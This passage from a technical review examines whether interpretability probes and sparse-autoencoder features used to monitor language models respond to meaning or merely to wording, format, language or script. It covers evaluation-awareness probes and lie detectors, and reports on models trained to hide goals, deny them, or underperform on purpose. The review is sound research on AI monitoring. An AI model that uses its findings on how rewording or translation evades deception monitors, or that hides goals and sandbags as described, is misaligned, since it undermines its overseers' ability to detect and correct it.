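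Other researchers have improved performance by steering. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, chose features that respond to the vocabulary of reasoning. Strengthening these features raised benchmark scores by 2.2 per cent and made the chains of thought 20.5 per cent longer. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* starts with features that promote keywords for a particular strategy, then ranks them by how well they control the model. It reports a gain of 7 percentage points in accuracy.

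These gains don't prove that the features track reasoning either. Ma and colleagues point out that earlier work improved benchmark scores with simple changes to the words a model produces. A feature that only makes a model write "wait" more often could also improve scores, by giving the model more text in which to find a mistake.

### Training features on longer stretches of text

The poor results might come from how SAEs are trained rather than from what language models represent. A standard SAE reconstructs one token's activation at a time, which rewards it for recording the exact word. To change this, several groups have trained SAEs on longer spans. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average the activations over a whole conversation turn. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026)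 describes features for whole reasoning steps, given the preceding steps.

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) kept one set of features per token but changed the training objective. They reasoned that a text's topic usually stays the same from one token to the next, while grammar and word choice change quickly. In a sentence about photosynthesis, a feature for plant biology should stay active throughout, but a feature for plural nouns should fire only on words such as "plants".

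Their Temporal SAE reserves a fifth of its dictionary for such lasting features. Let $z_t$ be the activations of these features at a token and $z_{t-1}$ those at the token before it. For each token, training minimises a term of the form

$$-\log \frac{\exp\left(s(z_t, z_{t-1})\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(s(z_t, z_{t-1}^{(j)})\right)}$$

where $s$ measures similarity and the sum runs over the matching pair and pairs from other texts in the batch. The term is small when neighbouring tokens have similar features and tokens from different texts do not. Without the comparison with other texts, the SAE could satisfy the objective by giving every token the same features.

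The change worked as intended. Probes identified the subject of an exam question more accurately from a few Temporal SAE features than from a few features of two standard kinds of SAE. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced the comparison used in training with a simple penalty on changes between neighbouring tokens, accuracy in identifying the subject fell by 7 percentage points in a small model.

However, each subject has its own vocabulary, so the lasting features could respond to words used in genetics or European history without representing what is being asked. A change of mind may also take only one sentence, so an objective that rewards stability could make the autoencoder less likely to learn a feature for it.

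### Recognising a change of plan without "wait"

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs that use longer spans of text directly on reasoning. They trained five kinds of SAE on the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B, each with 65,536 features. BatchTopK, a standard design, and their own version of the Temporal SAE encoded single tokens. The other three averaged the activations over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens and encoded the average. Mean-Chunk reconstructs that average, Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, and Joint-Chunk does both.

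For the test, a language model wrote 500 passages for each of five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking. The researchers used 400 of them to choose one feature for each kind of reasoning and set its threshold so that it fired on at most 5 per cent of ordinary documents. For each of the other 100 passages, the language model then wrote two new ones:

- A cue-free passage expresses the same kind of reasoning without the usual words. For instance, "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" describes backtracking without "wait".
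- A cue-only passage keeps the topic and some telltale words but drops the reasoning. "Please wait by the entrance" contains "wait", but nobody changes a plan.

Cue-free recall, the share of cue-free passages on which the feature fires, measures invariance. Cue-only rejection, the share of cue-only passages on which it does not fire, measures specificity. For backtracking, the single Mean-Chunk feature had a cue-free recall of 66 per cent, so it recognised most changes of plan written without their usual vocabulary. Both token-level SAEs scored under 5 per cent. The Mean-Chunk result is better than Ma and colleagues' results would suggest, though the new test did not include a search for each feature's weaknesses.

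Wang, Yang and colleagues also average cue-free recall and cue-only rejection over the five kinds of reasoning. A detector that never fires would score 50 per cent on this measure, because it would reject every cue-only passage. Doubling the score and subtracting 100 gives the more informative difference between the two firing rates:

| SAE | Average score | Cue-free firing rate minus cue-only firing rate |
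|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 46.6% | −7 points |
| Temporal | 25.9% | −48 points |
| Joint-Chunk, three settings | 59.2–64.0% | +18 to +28 points |

The Temporal SAE's features fired far more often on text that had the stock phrases but no reasoning than on reasoning written without those phrases. Joint-Chunk's features did the opposite, so they responded more to meaning than to the chosen words.

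However, the choice of words favoured the chunk-level SAEs. Each cue-only passage had to contain the tokens that had triggered the BatchTopK and Temporal features, and the cue-free passages had to avoid them. The paper describes no similar attempt to find words that trigger the chunk-level features. Those features might respond to other words, such as those for obstacles and alternatives, which many cue-free passages would still contain. The test is therefore convincing evidence that the token-level features depend on particular words, but weaker evidence that the chunk-level features don't. A word-count classifier trained on the original passages and tested on the rewritten ones would help to settle this.

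The passages also suited averaging over long spans, since each had about 280 to 420 words and spread its reasoning over at least two chunks of 128 tokens. In a real chain of thought, a model may revise its conclusion in one sentence, and averaging over a chunk could dilute that signal, just as averaging over a very long prompt made a linear probe miss short attacks. The results come from one layer of one model, and the paper doesn't mention any human check of the passages.

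### Where the new methods lose

On the original passages, which could contain the usual phrases, the Temporal SAE had the highest recall across the five kinds of reasoning. An auditor who expects those phrases might therefore catch more cases with it, but also get many false alarms where the phrases appear without the reasoning.

No chunk-level design did best at everything. Cross-Chunk was best at matching passages from the same document that shared few words. The right passage was among its first five choices 77 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the Temporal SAE. Mean-Chunk did better at detecting reasoning. This makes sense if predicting a neighbouring passage mainly rewards tracking the topic, which usually stays the same across a document while the step of reasoning changes. When the researchers gave more weight to predicting the neighbour in Joint-Chunk, recall on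 the original reasoning passages fell. The token-level SAEs also grouped economics and mathematics papers by subject better than the chunk-level ones.

Temporal SAEs also have drawbacks. In Bhalla and colleagues' tests, some features stayed active after the text changed to an unrelated subject. This may reflect what the language model itself retains, but an auditor could mistake it for a response to the new text. When the researchers compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its immediate neighbour, probes became 11 points better at identifying which question a token came from and 10 points worse at identifying its part of speech.

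On standard measures of SAE quality, the Temporal SAE scored about the same as other SAEs or slightly lower. In the smaller of two models, for example, its feature labels scored 0.81, compared with 0.85 for BatchTopK. A gap of this size means little because the scores varied widely from feature to feature. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* also found that common SAE benchmarks can give noticeably different results when rerun on the same SAE with a different random seed.

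## Do probes for truth, deception and evaluation awareness survive rewording?

Harmful requests and reasoning have a typical vocabulary, but truth doesn't. "Oslo is the capital of Norway" and "Oslo is the capital of Sweden" differ only in a name, so a probe can't separate them by detecting words typical of true statements. Lies and safety tests often lack telltale words too. Probes for these concepts can still pick up other surface cues, such as a multiple-choice layout or an instruction to lie. When such a probe fails on new prompts, better training examples often fix the problem. In one large study of truth, however, probes did badly on altered text even after training on text altered in the same way. This failure is more worrying because the problem may be in the model's activations rather than the probe.

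### Real requests in the format of an exam

Auditors worry that a model may recognise when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would in real use. Several groups have looked for this ability by training probes to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages, but benchmark questions usually have a rigid layout that users' messages lack.

Devbunova tested probes on Llama 3.1 8B with prompts that varied independently in purpose (test or real request) and format (benchmark or casual). The tests in benchmark format came from three collections of exam-style questions, and the real requests in casual format came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with a chatbot. To produce real requests in benchmark format, a language model rewrote some of the ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice questions or word problems. The tests in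 casual format were the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dataset that tests reasoning about conversations.

The standard probe was trained only on exam questions and casual requests, as in earlier studies, while the paired probe was trained on all four sets. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
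| Tests, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests, casual format | 0% | 100% |
| Real requests, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Real requests, casual format | 0% | 0% |

By the four-cell arithmetic, layout changed the standard probe's response by 97 percentage points on average, and purpose changed it by 2. For the paired probe, layout changed the response by 3 points and purpose by 96. The standard probe classified almost none of the real requests as tests when the rewriting model gave them an academic tone but no exam layout, so it was not responding to formal language. An auditor who used the standard probe would probably get a false alarm whenever a student pasted in a homework question with four options.

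### Did the paired probe learn what a test is?

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying concept, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence against the standard probe. Each of the four sets has its own source, and the paired probe was tested on prompts from the same sources as its training prompts. It could have succeeded by learning to separate exam collections and MuTual from ShareGPT, whether or not the prompts had been rewritten.

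Some cues would have helped. The real requests in benchmark format all came from one rewriting model, so they probably share its style. The MuTual lines are also shorter than the casual requests, because Devbunova matched the length of the requests to the exam questions, not to these lines.

The perfect score on casual tests is a reason for doubt. Devbunova calls this set an approximation, and an opening line cut out of its dialogue may give no hint of a test. If a human reader couldn't tell that the line came from a test, a probe for evaluation awareness shouldn't flag it, and the standard probe's 0 per cent would be correct. A probe that flags every such line has more likely learned to recognise the style of MuTual's text.

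Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither probe flagged any of them as a test. That could be correct, since a real user might send the same harmful request. But earlier probes by Nguyen and colleagues consistently classified safety benchmarks as tests, so two probes for evaluation awareness can classify similar material in opposite ways.

A better check would be to leave all of MuTual and one of the exam collections out of the paired probe's training, then test the probe on both, and on casual tests that human readers recognise as tests. Until someone does this on more than one 8-billion-parameter model, the paired result mainly shows that the standard probe's dependence on layout is avoidable.

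### Sixteen matched pairs

Another way to keep a probe from learning exam layout is to leave layout out of its training data. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one says that the model is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The probe's direction is the average difference between the model's activations on the two prompts, and a prompt's score is the position of its activations along that direction.

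The direction was tested in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, using messages from real users and prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in every model, while random directions stayed near 0.5. This result is modest, given that the layer was the best of many.

The pairs prevent the probe from learning exam layout, but they differ in exactly the words that name an evaluation, so the direction could represent words like "evaluator". Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the test prompts also differ in topic, style and length, but they consider a surface explanation unlikely because the training pairs were so well matched.

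One of their results counts against this. In the middle layers of Nemotron, the largest model, averaging the scores over all tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 on MASK, an honesty benchmark. This means that MASK prompts usually scored as more like real use than the real messages did. A threshold set on mathematics and trivia questions therefore separated MASK prompts from real messages in the wrong direction. If the direction represented being tested, it should have put all these benchmarks on the same side.

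Steering also doesn't show whether the direction responds to wording or meaning. Pushing Qwen3 8B towards the evaluation end of the direction made it mention being tested more openly, raising its rating by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. A direction for the word "evaluator" might have the same effect. A more informative experiment would run these directions on Devbunova's four sets of prompts, and both groups have published their code.

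### Typos, Yoda and unfamiliar text

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, by contrast, Haller and colleagues altered true and false statements, then trained and tested new truth probes on each altered version. A low score therefore can't mean that a probe trained on the original statements failed on the altered ones.

They altered the statements in five ways:

- Typos, with increasing numbers of misspelled characters.
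- Stray punctuation, also in increasing amounts.
- Negation, which makes each true statement false and each false one true.
- The word order of Yoda, a *Star Wars* character, as in "Much to learn, you still have."
- Machine translation into French and Spanish.

To compare these changes on one scale, they measured how unfamiliar each statement was to the model. The measure, perplexity, depends on the probability that the model gives each token after reading the tokens before it:

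$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $u_i$ is the $i$th token. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, and if the probability is one in a hundred, the perplexity is 100. Developers rarely publish their training data, but the makers of the OLMo models do. For those models, perplexity was closely related to how often short word sequences from the statements occurred in the training data.

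Haller and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the probes' AUROC against average perplexity. A steeper downward slope means that truth becomes harder to read more quickly as the text becomes less familiar. These are the slopes for a small neural network used as a probe on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Dataset | Content | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions from many subjects | −1.76 |
| OpenBookQA | Questions that need some reasoning | −0.77 |
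| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | −0.47 |
| True-False | Simple factual statements | −0.43 |

Performance also dropped on exam questions that the model answered correctly in an ordinary test, so the drop wasn't limited to facts it didn't know.

The sizes of the slopes are hard to interpret. The paper calls them standardised, but an ordinary standardised slope with one predictor is a correlation, which can't be lower than −1. One of the slopes is −1.76, and elsewhere the paper gives −0.53 for what appears to be the same probe, model and dataset. The direction of the effect, which was the same for all four datasets, is safer to rely on than comparisons of its size between datasets.

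Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. Translation barely changed perplexity but reduced AUROC more than expected from the other alterations. AUROC also fell less on some topics that were already unfamiliar to the model, such as electrical engineering, than on familiar ones such as American history.

### Does the altered text still say the same thing?

Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of truth depends on superficial resemblance to its training data. That conclusion requires the altered statements to keep their meaning or, in the case of negation, to reverse it cleanly. A few typos in "Oslo is the capital of Norway" do little harm. But the truth of an answer to an exam question may depend on one technical term or digit, and a typo there can destroy the information. Machine translation can do the same by choosing the wrong sense of a term. The slope is steepest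 on MMLU, where this loss of meaning seems most likely, and flattest on simple statements, although harder facts might also be more fragile in the model itself.

Haller and colleagues give no figures in the main text for how well people could judge the altered statements. They concede that some changes are unnatural and that it is hard to automatically produce paraphrases that preserve meaning. Some of the decline could therefore come from altered statements that read unnaturally or no longer mean the same thing.

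The probes may also have missed information that was still present in the models. They read only the last token, and Yoda's word order changes which word comes last. Typos break words into unusual tokens, so a probe might need more examples to find the same distinction. The neural-network probe's performance declined most steeply on Llama 3.1 70B, but when the researchers asked the models directly whether a statement was true, larger models' performance declined slightly less. The larger model evidently could still use some information that the probe had trouble finding.

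Negating the statements lowered neither familiarity nor AUROC, but a probe can pass this test without representing truth. It might detect only whether words usually go together, as "Oslo" and "Norway" do. A strong association indicates truth in ordinary statements but falsehood when every statement is negated, so a retrained probe would only need to reverse its sign. A mixture of affirmed and negated statements would rule this out, because association alone would no longer predict truth.

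There is less evidence for fixed probes, which are the kind monitors use. In *The Confidence Manifold*, adding an opening phrase to the answers lowered a probe's AUROC by 7.2 per cent, to 0.926 on new questions.

The near-chance probe scores on paraphrases in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* are weak evidence that the probes depend on wording, because something besides the wording probably changed in that test. Zolfaghari trained an "honest" version of each model on correct answers and a "dishonest" version on incorrect ones, then trained probes to tell the versions apart. For four of the five models, the probes also worked almost perfectly on exam questions from seven other subjects, where they should have failed if they depended on the wording of the original questions.

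### A lie and a line in a play

Hardly any studies reword a lie without changing anything else. Most recent experiments on deception either change the setting around the lie or keep text that looks deceptive but remove the deceit.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, did the latter with two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had built for Llama 3.3 70B. One probe had learned from instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the other from role-play in which a character has a reason to lie. Gupta and colleagues count every response in these tests as honest, so every alarm is false:

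| Setting | Example from the model's response | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | The Mona Lisa is "utterly-unknown" | 87–100% |
| A game of wrong answers | The Eiffel Tower is a trellis for dancing vines | 87–100% |
| An actor rehearsing a scene | "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." | 87–100% |
| A medieval peasant | The human eye can see evil spirits | 4% and 96% |
| An alien visiting Earth | The largest country is Russia | under 36% |
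| Paraphrasing or translating a character's lie | An athlete says his injured ankle is much better | under 36% |

The actor's line is the best example because it was a lie in the original role-play data, whereas the actor says the same words in rehearsal without deceiving anyone. The sarcasm and game examples are less decisive, since a detector of false statements would fire on them too. On the peasant example, the probe trained on role-play gave 96 per cent and the other probe gave 4 per cent, which fits a detector of role-play better than a detector of deceit.

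The lower rates are not good evidence of specificity. The alien in the printed example says something true, so there may be little falsehood to detect. The paraphrases and translations also come with remarks from the assistant, such as saying that a paraphrase follows. Gupta and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over all the tokens in the assistant's message, so these remarks could have diluted the probe's response to the lie.

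Some of the alarms that Gupta and colleagues would count as errors are correct under a different definition of lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says in its normal role as an assistant. Under this definition, a model that plays a medieval physician and states a medical falsehood is lying, because the user receives the same false information whether or not the model is playing a role.

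### When the prompt gives the answer away

von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three models, which answered factual questions either as an ordinary assistant or as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther and an astronomer who believes that the Sun circles the Earth. At first every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the same character prompt. Many of the eight existing probes they tested did badly, especially in this version.

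Three further tests set truth against something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** A scoring rule and several worked examples reward wrong answers, so a wrong answer becomes the more probable continuation.
- **A character's belief.** The prompt says that Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to state that belief.
- **Obedience.** The model has to answer 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, while the incorrect "[11]" follows it.

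Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. A new linear probe passed all three and did best overall. It was trained on elementary facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions. Because that training resembles the obedience test, the probe's success on the other two tests is better evidence that it generalises than its success on that one.

An instruction to deceive can have the same effect as a character prompt. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for a lie detector on two Llama models, but these figures combine instructed deception with spontaneous deception. The detector separated instructed deception from honest answers almost perfectly but barely detected spontaneous deception. Auditors most want to find spontaneous deception, so the combined figures are misleading.

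### Ally and rival

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can look perfect and then give exactly the wrong answers. In a simple game, a model's prompt gives the value of an access flag, 0 or 1, and someone asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The two prompts differ by one word.

Suppose researchers train a truth probe only on conversations with allies. The true value $t$ and the answer that the game requires, $a$, are then always equal, so the training data can't determine which of them the probe learns. With rivals $a = 1 - t$, and swapping the two labels turns any AUROC into one minus its value:

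$$\text{AUROC}_a = 1 - \text{AUROC}_t$$

In a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned through rewards to lie to every rival, the probe's scores gave an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth and 0.994 for the required answer, so the probe had apparently learned the required answer instead of the truth. The truth could still be read from the same activations, because a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 for it.

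This probe also had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels. The prompt also states the flag's value, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of it. The result still shows that a probe can score very low even when the information is present.

Retraining a probe for each prompt can create misleading differences. Jayabahu tested Llama 3.1 8B with 14 variants of the system prompt and trained a new probe on the ally conversations for each. On the rival conversations, these probes' AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe trained on another prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. This suggests that much of the variation came from retraining the probes, not from changes in how the model represents the truth. Haller and colleagues' results are less likely to have this problem, because they tested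 each probe on the same kind of altered statement they had trained it on.

### Repairing the probe

Deception probes that fail in new settings seem to resemble Devbunova's standard probe more than Haller and colleagues' truth probes. The activations often still contain the information, but the probe has learned the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two sets of responses about insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Probes trained on the new sets scored between 0.869 and 0.950, even when they could use only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most.

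Yoo and Skapars then tried to improve the probe without using examples from the new settings. They had a language model describe what each of the 100 directions seemed to represent and rate how well each would generalise. Restricting the probe to the 19 best-rated directions raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading set, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. The original probe therefore generalised poorly partly because it gave weight to features specific to the role-play data.

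The other obvious fix is to train probes on more varied data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts, many of which end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "Yes" or "No". Either reply can be honest or a lie, depending on the earlier answer, so a probe can't do well on these transcripts by learning that one of the two words indicates lying.

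Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested the probe on two versions of one model, only one of which had a hidden goal. Both versions denied having it, so the same denial was a lie from one and honest from the other. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, which the wording of the denials can't explain. However, the two versions were trained differently, and the probe may have detected traces of that training. Zolfaghari found that probes could almost perfectly separate models trained on two random sets of unrelated data. Those probes had learned to detect such traces and Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe had not, so this explanation is less likely here, but it isn't ruled out.

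A test within a single model avoids the problem. The researchers trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with customers on a free plan. With enterprise customers, the probe flagged 94 per cent of the false denials and 2 per cent of honest denials of other goals. With free customers, it flagged 2 per cent of the denials of the cloud-provider goal. The same sentence from the same model received different scores depending on whether the goal was active.

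Across eight models with hidden goals, the probe's AUROC was above 0.9 for five and only 0.63 for the worst. Comparing how likely each model was to admit or deny lying worked about as well, with a median of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. The worst case was a model trained to underperform in mathematics, and the researchers suggest that it may not believe it has this goal. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour, which supports their explanation. But almost any miss could be explained this way without an independent way to establish what a model believes.

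## Does a feature found in English respond to the same content in other languages?

A paraphrase usually keeps some of the original words, but a translation replaces nearly all of them. A feature labelled "references to coffee" that really responds to the token "coff" should not fire on "kafa", the Serbian word for coffee, while a feature for coffee itself should. Translation priming tests people in much the same way. The test also matters in practice because auditors usually find and label features with English text, while people talk to models in many languages.

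A translation keeps the original's numbers, most of its punctuation, many of its names and roughly the order of its facts. Words with a shared origin can also look alike, as "corruption" and the Serbian "korupcija" do. The topic stays the same too, so a feature that responds to lying as a topic would pass a translation test. Translation therefore tests invariance but not specificity. For harmful requests, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares literal translations with versions adapted to the local culture, which keep the harmful intent but change more of the surface form.

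### One language in two alphabets

An ordinary translation changes the language and the wording, and often the script too, so if a feature doesn't respond to the translation, we can't tell which change is responsible. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, separated these changes using Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A computer can convert Serbian text from one alphabet to the other letter for letter, so "kafa" becomes "кафа" and only the script changes, while the language, wording and meaning stay the same.

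Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations that researchers use to test translation systems. About a third of the sentences come from news reports, a third from children's educational books and a third from travel guides. Each sentence has four versions: English, Russian, Serbian in Latin letters and Serbian in Cyrillic. For each version, Karne added a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, making 3,600 texts in total.

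Claude wrote the English paraphrases and translated them into Russian and Serbian. Two native speakers of each language then judged whether the paraphrases kept the meaning and sounded natural, and corrected those that did not. They accepted 96 per cent of the English paraphrases unchanged, 91 per cent of the Russian and 71 per cent of the Serbian. Most corrections changed only a few words. A failure here is less likely to come from a bad paraphrase than a failure in the many studies from earlier sections that report no such check.

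### How many features do two versions share?

The main model was Gemma 3 27B, with an SAE of 16,384 features at each of its 62 layers. Karne recorded which features were active at the last token of each text, usually the closing full stop, where the model has read the whole sentence. The overlap between two texts $s$ and $s'$ is the Jaccard index, the number of features active on both divided by the number active on at least one:

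$$J(s, s') = \frac{|F(s) \cap F(s')|}{|F(s) \cup F(s')|}$$

Here $F(s)$ is the set of features active on text $s$. Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. When sets partly overlap, the score is lower than the fraction of features they share, because every feature that appears in only one set makes the denominator larger. For example, if two texts have 22 active features each, about the average at layer 31, a score of 0.50 means they share about 15. The last column of the table applies the same conversion to the other scores, which are averages over all layers.

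| What differs | Texts compared | Mean overlap | Shared features out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording | English original and paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 15 |
| All three | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 |
| All three and the content | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 5 |

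In the last two rows, an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share more than twice as many features as two unrelated sentences, even though they have almost no written words in common. This overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. A dictionary of English word detectors could not produce this result. The result agrees with the patching experiments on shared concepts, though Karne only measured which features were active and didn't intervene on them.

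The result doesn't show how much of the content the shared features capture. The unrelated sentence usually has a different topic and a different claim, so features for topics such as skiing or disease could account for much of the difference. Comparing sentences that share a topic but make different claims, such as reports of two different bird flu outbreaks, would show how much depends on the claim.

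The order of the first three rows also depends on the choice of texts. Serbian and Russian are closely related, and two unrelated languages would probably share fewer features. The overlap for wording depends on how freely Claude paraphrased. The script result is easier to interpret because only the letters change. Cyrillic uses about 15 per cent more tokens than Latin for the same Serbian text, but differences in token count explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in overlap. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same general pattern with lower scores, including 0.48 for script.

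### Why romanised text gives a different answer

An earlier study seems to contradict the finding that script matters little. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used software to convert text in Hindi, Chinese and other languages into Latin letters. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap between the features for the original and converted text was mostly below 0.3. The converted text also shared almost no features with English, even though both used the Latin alphabet. For Hindi, even removing the accents from the converted text produced a largely different set of features.

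Karne counted every active feature, but Verma and colleagues counted only those that respond much more to one language than to others. Features for recognising Hindi understandably rely on its script, which is an excellent clue to the language, so their result is little evidence about features for content. Karne adds that romanised text of this kind is largely artificial and seldom appears in training data, whereas Serbians write in both alphabets. For an auditor, the Serbian result is the better guide to ordinary users, and the romanised one is closer to what might happen if someone deliberately wrote in an unusual form.

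Script may matter more near the output. *RomanLens* (2025) reports that when models complete text in several non-Latin scripts, though not in Chinese, their last six or seven layers form romanised versions of the words before the models produce the native script. Layers that select letters could plausibly treat two alphabets differently even if earlier layers don't.

### Do the labels hold in Serbian?

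Auditors don't usually compare whole sets of features. They look up a single feature by its label, so Karne also tested labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory of SAE features. For each sentence, Karne selected features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. A language model then removed those whose labels described formatting, script or a particular language instead of content. If the label "diseases and conditions" describes a feature correctly, the feature should also fire when the same sentence about diseases appears in another form. The table shows how often these features failed to fire:

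| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed 7.3 per cent of English paraphrases and an average of 30.1 per cent of Serbian versions, about four times the rate. They also missed Cyrillic text 1.35 times as often as the same text in Latin letters. One feature, labelled "Olympic athletes", fired on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier but not on the Cyrillic Serbian version, which an auditor could not have predicted from the label.

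At layer 53, the features fired on about 70 per cent of the Serbian versions but on only 4 or 5 per cent of unrelated Serbian sentences. They evidently respond to something about the content in Serbian too, though less reliably than in English.

### How the selection affects the figures

The fourfold difference between English and Serbian is partly due to how Karne chose the features. A model could have 300 features, with 100 that respond only to English and Russian, 100 only to English and Serbian, and 100 only to Russian and Serbian. Each language has the same number of features, but a researcher who keeps only those that fire in both English and Russian will get the first 100, none of which respond to Serbian. If the researcher selected on English and Serbian instead, none of the features would respond to Russian.

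Real features are less extreme, but the same bias applies. Each feature had already fired on one English and one Russian version of the sentence, which makes it more likely to fire on another version in those languages, but it had not been required to fire on a Serbian version. Karne acknowledges this and describes the absolute miss rates across languages as upper bounds. One way to measure the bias would be to select features that fire in Serbian and Russian, then count how often they fail to fire on the English version.

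The selection affects two other comparisons less. It used no Serbian text in either alphabet, so it can't easily explain why the features miss Serbian in Cyrillic more often than in Latin script. It used both English and Russian, yet at layer 53 the features missed Russian originals about twice as often as English paraphrases. Some of that difference may come from the translations, because a professional translated the Russian original and Claude translated the paraphrase used for selection.

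Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text most common in the model's training data. English makes up about 40 to 45 per cent of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, compared with 6 to 7 per cent for Russian and less than 0.3 per cent for Serbian. By one estimate, about 70 per cent of written Serbian is in Latin letters. Miss rates rise as the text gets rarer. The explanation is reasonable, but it rests on four kinds of text, and the features could also do better on Latin-script Serbian because some of its words resemble English ones. The pattern appeared in smaller Gemma models too. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the features missed 54 per cent of Serbian versions at the last layer tested.

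### What counts as a miss?

Some misses may be weak responses. These SAEs set a feature's activation to zero unless it passes a threshold, and at layer 31 the typical active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, so a response about 40 per cent weaker would count as no response. Karne also read activations only at the last token, so a feature could have fired on the word for "disease" and switched off before the full stop. Taking a feature's highest activation anywhere in the text would catch such cases. But when Karne calculated the overlaps this way, nearly all of them came out close to 1, whether or not the sentences were related.

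In other cases the label was wrong about the English text as well. Karne manually examined 60 misses and found that 92 per cent of the labels at least partly described the feature's strongest examples, but only 58 per cent of the missed sentences contained the labelled concept, even partly. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiations with prisoners, but not on the Cyrillic Serbian one. Going by its label, the feature should not have fired on any version. The miss rates therefore measure how consistently a feature responds to a sentence across languages, which is not always how well it detects the labelled concept.

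Karne illustrates the danger with a hypothetical feature for "deception" that works in English, weakens in Russian and weakens further in Cyrillic Serbian. The 300 sentences cover subjects such as tourism, science and politics, and the published labels include "musical instruments" and "airport". Safety features might be more or less consistent across languages than these, so they need their own tests.

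### Toxic comments

Insults are hard to translate because much of their force lies in particular words. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on SAE features from Gemma 2 9B to recognise toxic comments in English, then tested it in four other languages. For comparison, they trained a separate classifier in each language. The table gives the F1 scores and the overlap between the 20 most important features for English and the 20 most important for the other language.

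| Test language | Trained on English | Trained on the test language | Overlap of top 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.888 | 0.973 | 0.237 |
| Spanish | 0.768 | 0.926 | 0.212 |
| German | 0.710 | 0.945 | 0.098 |
| Chinese | 0.592 | 0.856 | 0.061 |

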